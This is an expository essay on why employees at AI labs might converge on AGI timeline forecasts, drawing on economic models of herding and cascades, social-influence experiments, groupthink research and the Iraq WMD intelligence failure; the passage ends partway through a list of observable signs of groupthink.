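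As Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in her slides on *Reputational Herding*, the model assumes that able managers each see part of the same truth, while the rest see unrelated noise. Two able managers will therefore tend to agree, even when both turn out to be wrong, so agreement makes a manager look able.

For example, suppose half of all forecasters are able. The able ones all see the same clue, which is right 70% of the time, and each of the others sees the result of a coin toss. Two forecasters answer yes or no in turn. An employer who assumes both report their clues honestly would estimate the second forecaster's chance of being able as follows.

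| What the employer knows | She agreed with the first | She disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome still unknown | 60% | 33% |
| She turned out to be right | 64% | 47% |
| She turned out to be wrong | 53% | 20% |

The second forecaster looks more able if she is wrong along with the first than if she is right alone, so she does best to agree even if her own evidence points to a different forecast. This incentive may be stronger for forecasts of AGI, because the outcome will stay unknown for years, and until then a manager can judge a forecaster only by who agrees with her.

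Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment* that herding in that paper's model doesn't require able managers' signals to be correlated, except in degenerate cases. The incentive to copy is therefore more general than the example suggests. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe some managers who follow the herd so that nobody can evaluate them and others who follow it to prove their quality.

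To detect reputational herding, a listener could compare the same people's named and anonymous forecasts. Colleagues who share good evidence should give roughly the same date for AGI in an anonymous survey as in a meeting with their boss. If they are protecting their reputations, their anonymous forecasts should be more spread out and, at a lab whose leaders predict AGI soon, later on average. Their stated dates should also shift when they leave or no longer need their colleagues' approval. People in a cascade would give the same answer in public and in private, because they believe what they say.

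### Echoes and well-connected colleagues

In a cascade of rational people, Carol and everyone after her understand that only the first two answers were informative. Real people may overlook this. Eyster and Rabin (2010) modelled people who assume that each earlier speaker's stated belief reflects only that speaker's own evidence, not what he had heard from others.

In this model, the third speaker hears two probabilities and treats them as separate evidence, although the second already includes the first speaker's clue. She therefore counts that clue twice. The fourth speaker counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times but her own clue only once. If the first few clues are misleading, they can outweigh any amount of later evidence. In Eyster and Rabin's main simulation, the group became completely certain of the wrong answer 11% of the time, even though everyone stated an exact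 probability and some private clues were very strong, conditions that would have protected rational people from this error. In an e-comment on the paper, Sánchez Peña (2026) repaired a gap in the proof that such groups always become certain of one answer or the other.

Eyster and Rabin also consider three people who speak in rotation forever, each receiving new evidence before every turn. Each would eventually learn the truth alone, but together they may become certain of something false. Colleagues who discuss timelines every week are more like these three people than like a queue of strangers.

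The economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel had described the same failure in 2003 and called it persuasion bias. In their model, people discuss a question over many rounds, and in each round they average the opinions they hear as though they were new information. A person's influence on the consensus therefore depends on her position in the network as well as on how much she knows.

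Suppose the team leader and nine engineers from the earlier example repeatedly replace their forecasts with the average of their own and the ones they hear. They eventually agree on a forecast that gives the leader's original forecast 36% of the weight and each engineer's 7%. If the original errors were independent, this consensus carries as much evidence as 5.8 independent forecasts. With 99 engineers, the leader's weight is still 34%, and the consensus of all hundred people carries only as much evidence as 8.5 independent forecasts.

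Adding more engineers never brings the leader's weight below a third. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that a large group learning by repeated averaging reaches the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A lab where everyone listens closely to the same few leaders would not meet this condition, however many people it hired.

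Echoes should make people more confident without new evidence. By contrast, groups of rational people who follow each other can be wrong often only if their members aren't very sure. If such groups settled on the wrong answer 40% of the time, their average confidence could be no higher than 60%. So if employees became more certain of a date between two meetings, but none could say what they had learned in between, echoes would be a likely cause. DeMarzo and colleagues also predict that views on many separate issues will line up along a single dimension. If an employee's AGI date predicted her views on open-weight models and export controls equally well, that would suggest she got them all from the same conversations, although a common outlook could produce the same pattern.

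### Denial that spreads

In the economist Roland Bénabou's 2013 model of groupthink, everyone on a joint project receives the same news. Expecting a bad outcome is unpleasant, so people are tempted to ignore bad news, though ignoring it leads to worse decisions. Whether denial spreads depends on how one person's denial affects the others.

Suppose an employee learns that her company's main bet will probably fail. The discomfort of facing the news equals the loss she expects, while ignoring it would lead to bad decisions that cost her 20. If her colleagues accept the news and stop spending, she expects to lose 10, so she faces it. If they ignore it and keep spending, she expects to lose 40, so she ignores it too. The same people with the same news could therefore all be realistic or all be in denial. Denial doesn't spread this way if her colleagues' persistence would reduce her loss, because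 the news is then easier for her to face. Denial tends to spread from leaders to subordinates, because a leader's mistakes affect subordinates more than theirs affect the leader.

The model doesn't determine the direction of the shared error at AI labs. For an employee whose savings are in company shares, the bad news might be that AGI is decades away, and denying it would make her forecast too early. An employee who fears that AGI will be catastrophic might instead avoid evidence that it is close. In both cases, employees' payoffs are closely linked, since the value of everyone's shares depends on what colleagues build and everyone would suffer from a disaster that a colleague caused.

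How people respond to new information would help to identify denial. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch proved that once a cascade has begun, everyone in it welcomes public information. People in denial would rather not have it. They might respond quickly to encouraging results and explain away discouraging ones, or treat a colleague who keeps a record of missed forecasts as disloyal. Denial should also produce the most distorted forecasts in those with the most at stake, among employees with the same access to evidence. Neither pattern would be expected if colleagues agreed because they shared good evidence.

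### Separating impressions from deference

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people in the AI forecasting community who quoted dates had worked them out for themselves. He worried that everyone might be updating on everyone else's dates as if they were independent, when all the knowledge "stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". He asked people who hadn't formed their own view to say whom they were deferring to and how.

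A commenter on the post suggested keeping both an independent impression, which is the date a person would give on the arguments alone, and the view she reaches after considering other people's opinions. Suppose an engineer's impression is 2036, but she acts on 2030 because her colleagues seem well informed. If she reports only 2030, a listener who has already heard from her colleagues will count their views twice. If she also reports 2036, he can combine that date with her colleagues' views himself. In the model of Peres and colleagues, people who report only their own signals are wrong more often than they need to be. An engineer who reports both dates avoids these extra errors because she can still act on the one that takes her colleagues' views into account.

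Clarke also surveyed readers about whom they deferred to on timelines, and 91 people responded in October 2022. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. These five people may therefore have provided only about three separate views.

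The respondents were self-selected forum users, not a sample of lab staff, and the survey didn't measure how much weight they gave to each person. It may also have understated deference, since people admire independent thinking and the line between it and deference is vague. One reader of the results admitted that her own view owed a great deal to Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. Explaining one's reasons doesn't fully solve this problem because, as a commenter on Clarke's post pointed out, people may think a technical argument persuaded them when they just trusted the person who made it.

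Another commenter had traced one of these chains. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain threshold, and when he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. He asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The commenter no longer remembered the threshold, but AI reached it about a year later. The dozen forecasts were worth little more than the one insider forecast they repeated, though that forecast was right.

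## Experiments on copying, discussion and double counting

The cascade model assumes that people copy others whenever the evidence favours copying. In experiments, people copy less often than that. This often costs them money, but it makes a long run of matching answers more informative than the model implies.

### Copying less than the model predicts

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns, each holding mostly a different type of ball. The experimenters secretly picked one urn. Subjects took turns privately seeing one ball from it and then announcing their guess about which urn it was, and they earned money if they were right. A single ball indicated the right urn two times in three. A cascade formed in most rounds where the early evidence favoured one urn.

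Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested in an experiment whether people who join a cascade reason as the model predicts, and found little support for it. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their subjects' choices much better than Bayesian updating.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this type. They contain 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people, according to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. When players should have followed others against their own signal, they chose wrongly more often than not. The average player gave up her own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. According to Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper, players who should have followed others earned 53% of what was available, hardly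 better than choosing at random.

In a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) challenged how Weizsäcker estimated those payoffs, so the 53% is open to dispute. The reluctance to follow others is better supported, since later researchers cite both papers as evidence for it.

Suppose the first two players in Anderson and Holt's game make the same guess, and the third draws a ball that contradicts it. If both earlier players went by their own balls, the odds are exactly 2 to 1 that the third player's ball is misleading. In the model, a cascade begins at this point, but by Weizsäcker's estimate, the average player would be undecided between following the earlier guesses and going by her own ball.

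This affects how much a listener can learn from later answers in a queue. In the earlier example of Ann, Bob and Carol, each employee had a clue that was right 70% of the time, and answers after the second added no evidence. If three in ten of the later employees instead report their own clue whatever they have heard, each further yes multiplies the odds by 1.15. Ten of them raise the odds from about 3 to 1 to about 12.5 to 1, which is as much evidence as 1.7 independent clues would add.

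### Seeing other people's estimates

The urn games allow only two answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked for numbers instead in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They split 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for every answer close to the truth. Between answers they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates.

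When students could see what others had said, their estimates converged, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. They also became more confident than students who saw nothing. An outside observer would have been worse off, because the right answer then lay nearer the edge of the group's range. On average, the observer had to include about one more estimate on each side of the middle before the range contained the right answer.

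The students did learn something from each other, however. For any group,

$$\text{average squared error of members} = \text{squared error of their average} + \text{variance of their estimates}$$

If the variance falls and the error of the average stays the same, the members must have become more accurate. The students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment therefore improved individually, but their average estimate did not.

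Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They recruited people online, in groups of forty, to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. In the decentralised groups, each person was linked to four others. Everyone first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of those four and revised their own. People earned more money for more accurate estimates.

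Across 13 such groups, the error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62, measured in standard deviations of the first answers. The error barely changed in groups whose members saw no one else's answers. The average improved because people with larger errors revised more than others who were equally far from their neighbours' average, which moved the group towards its more accurate members.

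The two experiments' results differ less than their titles suggest. Network shape can't explain the difference, because Lorenz and colleagues' students all saw the same information and had equal influence. Both experiments found a large loss of diversity, with the spread within Becker and colleagues' groups dropping from 0.96 to 0.55, and at most a small change in collective error. Lorenz and colleagues also saw a slight improvement, but it was only partly significant and they thought it might be specific to their questions.

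They attributed this to a few students who guessed far too high. The true number of murders was 198, but the arithmetic mean of the first guesses was 838. The researchers measured the group's accuracy with the geometric mean, which is much less affected by such guesses. It was 174. Showing students the arithmetic mean pushed their low guesses up towards the true number. If the typical guess had already been too high, the same push would have made the guesses less accurate. Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four datasets with 4,002 people and found that the effect of influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on the network.

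In Becker and colleagues' experiment, seeing other people's answers made individuals more accurate but reduced the benefit of asking more people. Before participants saw any other answers, one person missed by 0.99 on average and the combined answer of forty people, taken as their average, missed by 0.70, so asking all forty instead of one cut the error by 29%. After two revisions, the figures were 0.76 and 0.62, and asking all forty cut the error by only 18%.

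### What a prominent leader changes

Becker and colleagues also arranged some groups as a star, with one randomly chosen person at the centre. She saw the average of the other 39 people's estimates, and each of them saw only hers. The screens were the same in both arrangements, so the 39 had no indication that the number they saw came from one person.

| Arrangement | Error of the group's average before | After two revisions |
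|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Four neighbours each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, centre's estimate on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, centre's estimate on the wrong side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

"On the side of the truth" means that the central person's estimate pulled the group's average in the right direction, even if it was further off than the average. This happened in 30 of the 57 tasks, about what chance would give. When it did, the group improved much more than it did with equal influence, and when it didn't, the group did worse than if nobody had communicated. Centola's (2022) review, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing whether crowds are wise.

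The way people revised their estimates explains the size of the effect. In more than four in five revisions, the new estimate fell between the person's old estimate and the one shown on her screen. On average, these people gave their own estimate 63% of the weight in the first revision and 74% in the second. After two revisions at those rates in a star network, the centre's first guess has about 44% of the weight in the group's final average, and each other person's has 1.4%. If the forty first guesses had independent errors, the final average provides as much evidence as 4.9 of them.

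Labs don't choose their leaders at random, and a head of research may well forecast better than the average employee, but she would have to be much better to justify that weight. If errors are independent, the star network's weighting beats an equal average only if her typical error is less than about 30% of a colleague's. She needs less of an advantage if the staff all share a mistake that she doesn't. Even an ordinary forecaster at the centre could then help slightly, but only if she reached her view separately from them.

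In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2025) put subjects into networks of 18 and gave each a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Subjects guessed which of two states was true, saw their neighbours' guesses, and guessed again until nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. A majority of all 18 signals would be right about 96% of the time. Even in a network where everyone could see everyone else, groups did worse than either rational or naive learning predicts, because people in the minority tended to stick with their first guess.

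Networks with one person linked to everybody often failed even when most of the signals were right. The people at the hub gave too little weight to what they saw from others, and the others were reluctant to follow them. Agranov and colleagues changed the game so that the hub had no signal of her own and everyone knew it. This removed over 70% of the errors made in the original game by hubs whose signals were in the minority, and other people imitated the hub more. Those people had apparently been unsure whether she was passing on the group's evidence or defending her own.

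Becker and colleagues' subjects moved towards a central stranger without knowing that the stranger was central, while Agranov and colleagues' subjects knew who was at the centre and held back from following. Employees know who their leaders are, so in that respect they are more like the second group. But they may also believe that their leaders have better information, and agreeing with leaders may help their careers. Neither experiment included those reasons to follow. Both experiments suggest that a chief executive would gather the staff's evidence better by asking for it before announcing his own date.

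### Discussing what everyone already knows

In the experiments described so far, people exchanged only answers. Colleagues also exchange reasons, which should help because anyone with a private signal can describe it. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in 1985 with students who met in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president.

One candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, and his main rival had four of each. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose the better candidate. In other groups, each member read all four of his bad points but only two of his good ones, with different members reading different good points. The members of each of these groups together had the same information as before, but only 18% of the groups chose him. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best option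 looks poor to each member until they pool their evidence.

Simple probability explains part of the result. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all four members know comes up in 76% of discussions, while a fact that only one knows comes up in 30%. In a meeting of twenty, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up, while a fact that only one person knows still has a 30% chance. Members also arrive with a preference based on the shared facts, so they have little reason to look for more.

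In a 2012 meta-analysis, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than private information, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all the information. Groups that brought up more of their private information made better decisions.

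At a lab, everyone in a meeting about timelines may have seen the same chart of training results, while only one engineer knows that the test behind its best result was faulty. The group could easily discuss the chart in detail without the fault ever coming up. If people then left with the same forecast date, they would sound as if they had pooled their evidence, when they had mostly repeated what they all already knew.

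Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that the shared ones were misleading. If the shared evidence favors the right answer, a group that discusses nothing else will still reach it. Hidden-profile experiments therefore show that discussion is a poor way of bringing out private evidence, but they can't show how often private evidence would have changed a real decision.

### How listeners handle a repeated source

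A listener could in principle correct for all this by counting a repeated source only once. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people do so when they know exactly which source is repeated.

The subjects, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated an unknown number and earned more the closer they got. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally good signal. One group saw the four signals. Another saw A's signal and three averages, of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Since they knew A's signal and how the averages worked, they could recover the other three signals with simple arithmetic. They also had to pass a quiz on the procedure before starting.

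In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was 7.75. Subjects in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. Their median estimate was 9.1, compared with 8 for those who saw the raw signals. The two groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, each time in the direction that double counting would produce. The error cost subjects about €2.70 each, nearly half of what they typically earned for accuracy.

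Enke and Zimmermann scored each subject from 0, for someone who fully removed the overlap, to 1, for someone who simply averaged the four messages. The median score was 0.68. A person with that score gives A's signal about half the total weight instead of the correct quarter. But most subjects corrected for the overlap either almost fully or hardly at all. Those with better school grades and reasoning-test scores tended to correct more.

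| Version of the task | Median score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 |
| Triple pay | 0.65 |
| Asset market, with feedback after every round | 0.69 |
| Altered design, with a stated starting belief | 0.39 |
| Subjects read the instructions at their own pace | 0.24 |
| Two computers, four messages | 0.25 |
| Two computers, two messages | 0.00 |
| Overlapping and separate signals in alternate tasks | 0.02 |

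Higher pay made people take longer without making them more accurate. Feedback hardly helped either, perhaps because a naive estimate is sometimes closer to the truth by luck. In the two versions with two computers, subjects did worse when they saw four messages instead of two, even though the calculation was the same, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Alternating between overlapping and separate signals almost eliminated the error, because it drew attention to the difference between them. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do worked about equally well.

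The exact size of the bias is uncertain, because the versions in the fourth and fifth rows were close to the original but produced much less neglect. People certainly double-count in this task, but 0.68 is at the high end of the experimental results.

With only four messages, even someone who ignores the overlap completely loses only a modest amount of precision, ending up with an estimate as precise as 2.3 independent signals out of a possible four. The loss grows with the number of messages, as it did with the internal chart of training results. With a hundred messages of the same kind, that person's estimate would be worth only 3.9 signals out of a hundred. Comparing two messages with four suggests that people are also more likely to miss the overlap when there is more to read. Someone reading forecasts from a hundred insiders faces both problems and has no diagram showing who talked to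 whom.

The experiment measured people's estimates but not their confidence. A listener who counts insiders mainly risks becoming overconfident. Lorenz and colleagues' finding that convergence raises confidence is more directly relevant to that risk, although their students were members of the group rather than outside listeners.

Enke and Zimmermann also tested a more natural case. A German research institute had contributed to a joint forecast of economic growth and had published a different forecast of its own at about the same time. Participants read newspaper reports of both forecasts and earned money for accurate estimates. Their estimates again suggested double counting. Readers can make the same mistake when a lab employee signs a joint statement and then gives her own forecast to a journalist.

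### Strangers for an hour, colleagues for years

Subjects in Becker and colleagues' experiment took part for only about 15 minutes and could not learn whom to trust. There was also little to learn, because accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on the next. Engineers who have worked together for years know whose predictions came true and who gets carried away, so they should combine their evidence on technical questions better than strangers do. Lorenz and colleagues also found that social influence did less damage on easier questions and among people who were surer of their answers. Both conditions probably hold when engineers discuss their own systems.

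AGI timelines offer few of these advantages. Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI correctly, but colleagues who have learned to trust each other's engineering judgment may trust each other's timelines too. Long acquaintance also brings pressure to agree, since an employee who disagrees with her team has to go on working with it. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded group pressure and authority and paid subjects only for being right, so the convergence they saw came from information alone. Convergence inside a lab could therefore be considerably stronger than in the experiments, although the reluctance to follow others that Weizsäcker found would weaken it.

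The experiments also can't supply the error correlation for a lab. Anderson and Holt, Agranov and colleagues, and Enke and Zimmermann all gave their subjects or computers separate signals, so they knew how much independent evidence existed and could measure how much of it people failed to use. Someone who hears from a hundred employees doesn't know whether they began with a hundred pieces of evidence or with three.

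## Groupthink in case studies, and how well the theory has held up

Unlike the experimenters, the psychologist Irving Janis studied real colleagues, using the records of government decisions. He started from President Kennedy's question after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961: "How could we have been so stupid?" In *Groupthink*, an early draft of an essay on the subject, Janis rejected stupidity as the answer because the planners were among the most talented people ever to serve in an American government. He thought that members of a close group can want unanimity so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically.

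### Janis's theory and his cases

Janis published the theory in 1972 and revised it in 1982. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the full model. Groupthink requires a fairly cohesive group, but cohesion alone doesn't produce it. Faults in the organisation make it more likely: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred option, it has no methodical way of comparing options, or its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also makes it more likely, whether the group faces an outside threat and sees little hope of a better solution than its leader's, or has lost confidence after recent failures.

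Janis expected eight symptoms under these conditions. Members think the group can't fail, and they don't question its morality. They explain away warnings together and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, believe everyone else agrees, and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some become what Janis called mindguards, who keep unwelcome information from the group. As a result, the group considers few alternatives, searches poorly for information, never returns to the options it rejected, and makes no plan for failure.

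Janis developed the theory from four American failures: the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam (Esser, 1998, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*). He contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. In 1982 he added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example. But he also drew two new conditions for groupthink from Watergate, shared ideology and stress from outside threats, so the case could hardly test them independently.

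Watergate also shows that whether a group seems close can depend on whom the observer counts as a member. The psychologist Bertram Raven examined relations among twelve of Nixon's men and found they were not close. Janis replied that the group that mattered had only five members, who got on well.

### What the tests found

The theory became famous, but researchers tested it relatively little. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested the whole model or whose results all supported it. Most of the experiments used students and varied one or two conditions at a time.

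Experiments gave little support to Janis's view that cohesion is central to groupthink. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups of friends discussed a problem no worse than groups of strangers. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, members of the less cohesive groups held back more information, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, although large groups held together by personal liking may make worse decisions. One plausible reason for these results is that people find it easier to disagree with colleagues they trust.

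Cohesion may still do harm when a group's reputation is at stake. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, gave some groups labels to make them feel like a unit. They also told some groups that if they performed poorly, trainers would show a video of their discussion in classes. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, but so did uncohesive groups under no threat. In another experiment, threatened groups did better if they had an excuse ready for performing poorly.

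The evidence on directive leaders is much more consistent. Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution, and their groups proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Directive leadership could therefore worsen the neglect of private information found in hidden-profile experiments. In Leana's experiment, groups whose directive leader announced a solution early tended to adopt it, but their members privately agreed with the chosen solution less than members of other groups did with theirs. Someone who heard only the group's decision would have overestimated how many members believed in it.

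Even this result is weaker than it sounds. Aldag and Fuller point out that a leader who discourages other options will, almost by definition, leave the group with fewer of them. The experiments on leadership style did find that a leader who speaks first narrows the discussion, but Turner and Pratkanis add that they found no harm to the group's performance.

Some evidence also suggests that methodical procedures help prevent groupthink. The jury in the drug trial of the carmaker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions, but two researchers who studied it found no symptoms of groupthink and credited the jury's orderly way of deciding. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten historical decisions and found that poor organisation and procedures were strongly linked to members' seeking agreement, while cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to it. They relied on books and articles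 by people who already knew how each decision had turned out, which may have biased the descriptions.

Clark McCauley reread Janis's cases in 1989 to see whether group members had believed what they agreed to. He concluded that some advisers on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam went along in public without being persuaded, but that members had come to believe the group's view in the other four groupthink decisions he examined. An anonymous survey could expose only agreement by people who were not persuaded, just as it could expose reputational herding but not cascades.

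Later evidence has also undermined two of Janis's original cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions. By 1998 scholars had access to declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis never saw, and much of this material didn't support his account. Turner and Pratkanis summarise Roderick Kramer's alternative explanation, that a wish to keep political power may have produced what looked like groupthink. If he is right, different incentives would have helped Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers more than a psychological theory.

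### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, though the State Department's analysts partly dissented on the nuclear judgment. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no substantial stockpiles and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. The case is useful here because the people who were wrong were trained experts with secret information, working for several agencies.

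Two official inquiries examined the failure. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, whose staff interviewed more than 200 people, blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active weapons programmes and called it a groupthink dynamic (*Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, 2004; quoted in CNN, 2004). The committee added that the agencies had formal procedures for challenging assumptions but hadn't used them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of the 2005 Robb–Silberman report to the president, traced the error source by source.

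Most of the evidence for mobile biological weapons factories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. Germany's intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Three other people supplied one report each. The estimate cited multiple sources, so readers couldn't tell that about 97% of the reports came from the same man. One of the other three was a known fabricator. The agency had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but never recalled his report, and analysts began using it again two months later.

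Nobody had properly checked Curveball either. The officials who circulated his reports thought their job was to pass them on, and left the checking to analysts. The analysts, who had never met him, trusted him because his reports were detailed, technically plausible and consistent with satellite pictures of the places he described. A CIA officer objected that the pictures showed only that he had been to those places. She was in effect applying Goldman's test. A former employee who had invented a weapons programme could have described the buildings just as well, so the match did little to show whether his story was true.

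The agencies' claims became more certain while their main source stayed the same. In December 2000 analysts wrote that a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they couldn't confirm it. By October 2001 a CIA centre judged that Iraq was still producing at least three such agents. In September 2002 the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units, and the estimate a month later expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. The WMD Commission noted that "a daily drumbeat of reports" can look like confirmation when every report has the same source. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the source, known as Curveball, also influenced assessments on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge.

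Several people did raise doubts, and the agencies recorded them:

- In May 2000 an American official who met Curveball reported that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none.
- In 2001 two foreign services noted that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the mobile factories used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites.
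- In April 2002 another foreign service warned that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his reporting was true.
- That autumn a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that he might be making things up.

The division chief passed the last warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that other sources supported the claim and, he told the commission, could not imagine that Curveball was "it". When the two sides debated the matter that December, the official who called the meeting deferred to the analyst who knew the case best, then played down the objections in his summary. The commission found that criticism grew milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the CIA. The division chief remembers raising the problem with the agency's two most senior officials, but both dispute his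 account. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, before he used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003.

*The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005) reports that Curveball's German handlers say they had told American officials his information was "not proven". The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He couldn't explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports.

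The nuclear assessment went wrong in a different way. Most agencies thought Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and they matched the material and dimensions of rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts treated this explanation as a cover story. They also took failed searches for the mobile factories as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well, but a search can't provide much evidence for a theory if both finding a weapon and failing to find one count in its favour.

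The Department of Energy's experts doubted that the tubes were for enrichment, yet the department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied partly on a report that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, which turned out to be based on forged documents. One witness denied any political pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding the programme. That sounds more like reputational herding than honest error.

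In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons. A senior intelligence officer told the commission that publishing the idea would have been very difficult, even as an exercise in arguing the other side.

This was probably not groupthink in Janis's sense. Analysts did explain away warnings and neglect alternatives, but the agencies were not one cohesive group. When the CIA questioned Curveball's reliability, a Pentagon intelligence official wrote that the CIA was "up to their old tricks". The commission blamed weak evidence and poor working methods, and reported that analysts universally denied changing their judgments under political pressure. The senators were divided on whether there had been such pressure.

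Much of the agreement also came from evidence that everyone could see. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had obstructed inspectors for years. Foreign intelligence services believed that it still had such weapons, and so did many of Saddam's own generals. American analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and the lesson they took from that mistake gave them a shared bias towards overestimating. AI researchers who have repeatedly underestimated progress could likewise overcorrect at the same time, without copying each other.

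### Choosing cases by how they ended

Researchers usually look for groupthink after a disaster. Aldag and Fuller argue that studying only fiascoes makes it impossible to learn what causes them, because nobody knows how often the same conditions precede good decisions. McCauley examined eight decisions, including two good ones, and all eight involved high cohesion and an outside threat. The other six conditions on his list were present 58% of the time in the groupthink decisions and 42% in the good ones. Taken at face value, these figures imply that finding one of those six conditions should multiply the odds of groupthink by only 1.4, but they come from very few decisions.

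Knowing a group's outcome can also change how people judge its process. Aldag and Fuller cite an experiment in which people who learned that a group had failed inferred that its process had been poor. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded statements in the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found twice as many signs of groupthink as signs against it. They acknowledged that they had no comparison group. A successful launch would not have led to an inquiry, so there would have been no similar report to compare.

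Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth partly avoided the problem in 1987 by scoring procedural defects in decisions from 19 international crises, some of which had turned out well for the United States and some badly. Decisions with more defects tended to have worse outcomes. This supports the last step of the theory, that a poor process leads to a poor result, but doesn't show that pressure to agree caused the poor process.

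The Iraq inquiries also began with a failure. The Senate committee's staff tried to set aside postwar findings until they had reviewed the earlier evidence, and the committee warned that careful analysis can be completely wrong and careless analysis right. The presumption that Iraq was hiding weapons work had been right before. In 1995 Iraq admitted that its pre-Gulf War biological weapons programme had been much larger than American agencies had estimated. An inquiry into the same analysts that year might have praised their suspicion and criticised them for not taking it further.

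### Evidence that would justify the word inside an AI lab

Janis wrote in 1989 that an observer should find practically all eight symptoms before calling something groupthink, along with the conditions that lead to it and the defects in decision-making that result. Few people who use the word apply that standard. In The Psychologist, Aldag describes how commentators blamed groupthink for mistakes over Covid, and critics have made the same charge about a survey of Anthropic's staff.

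An observer would first have to say which group she meant. A lab's leadership team resembles the small committees that Janis studied, while a staff of thousands does not. With enough access, she could then look for the following:

- Leaders announce a date for AGI before asking colleagues for theirs, and the colleagues' forecasts move towards it although no new result has appeared.
- Employees who argue for later dates lose influence, or someone keeps their memos from reaching the leadership.
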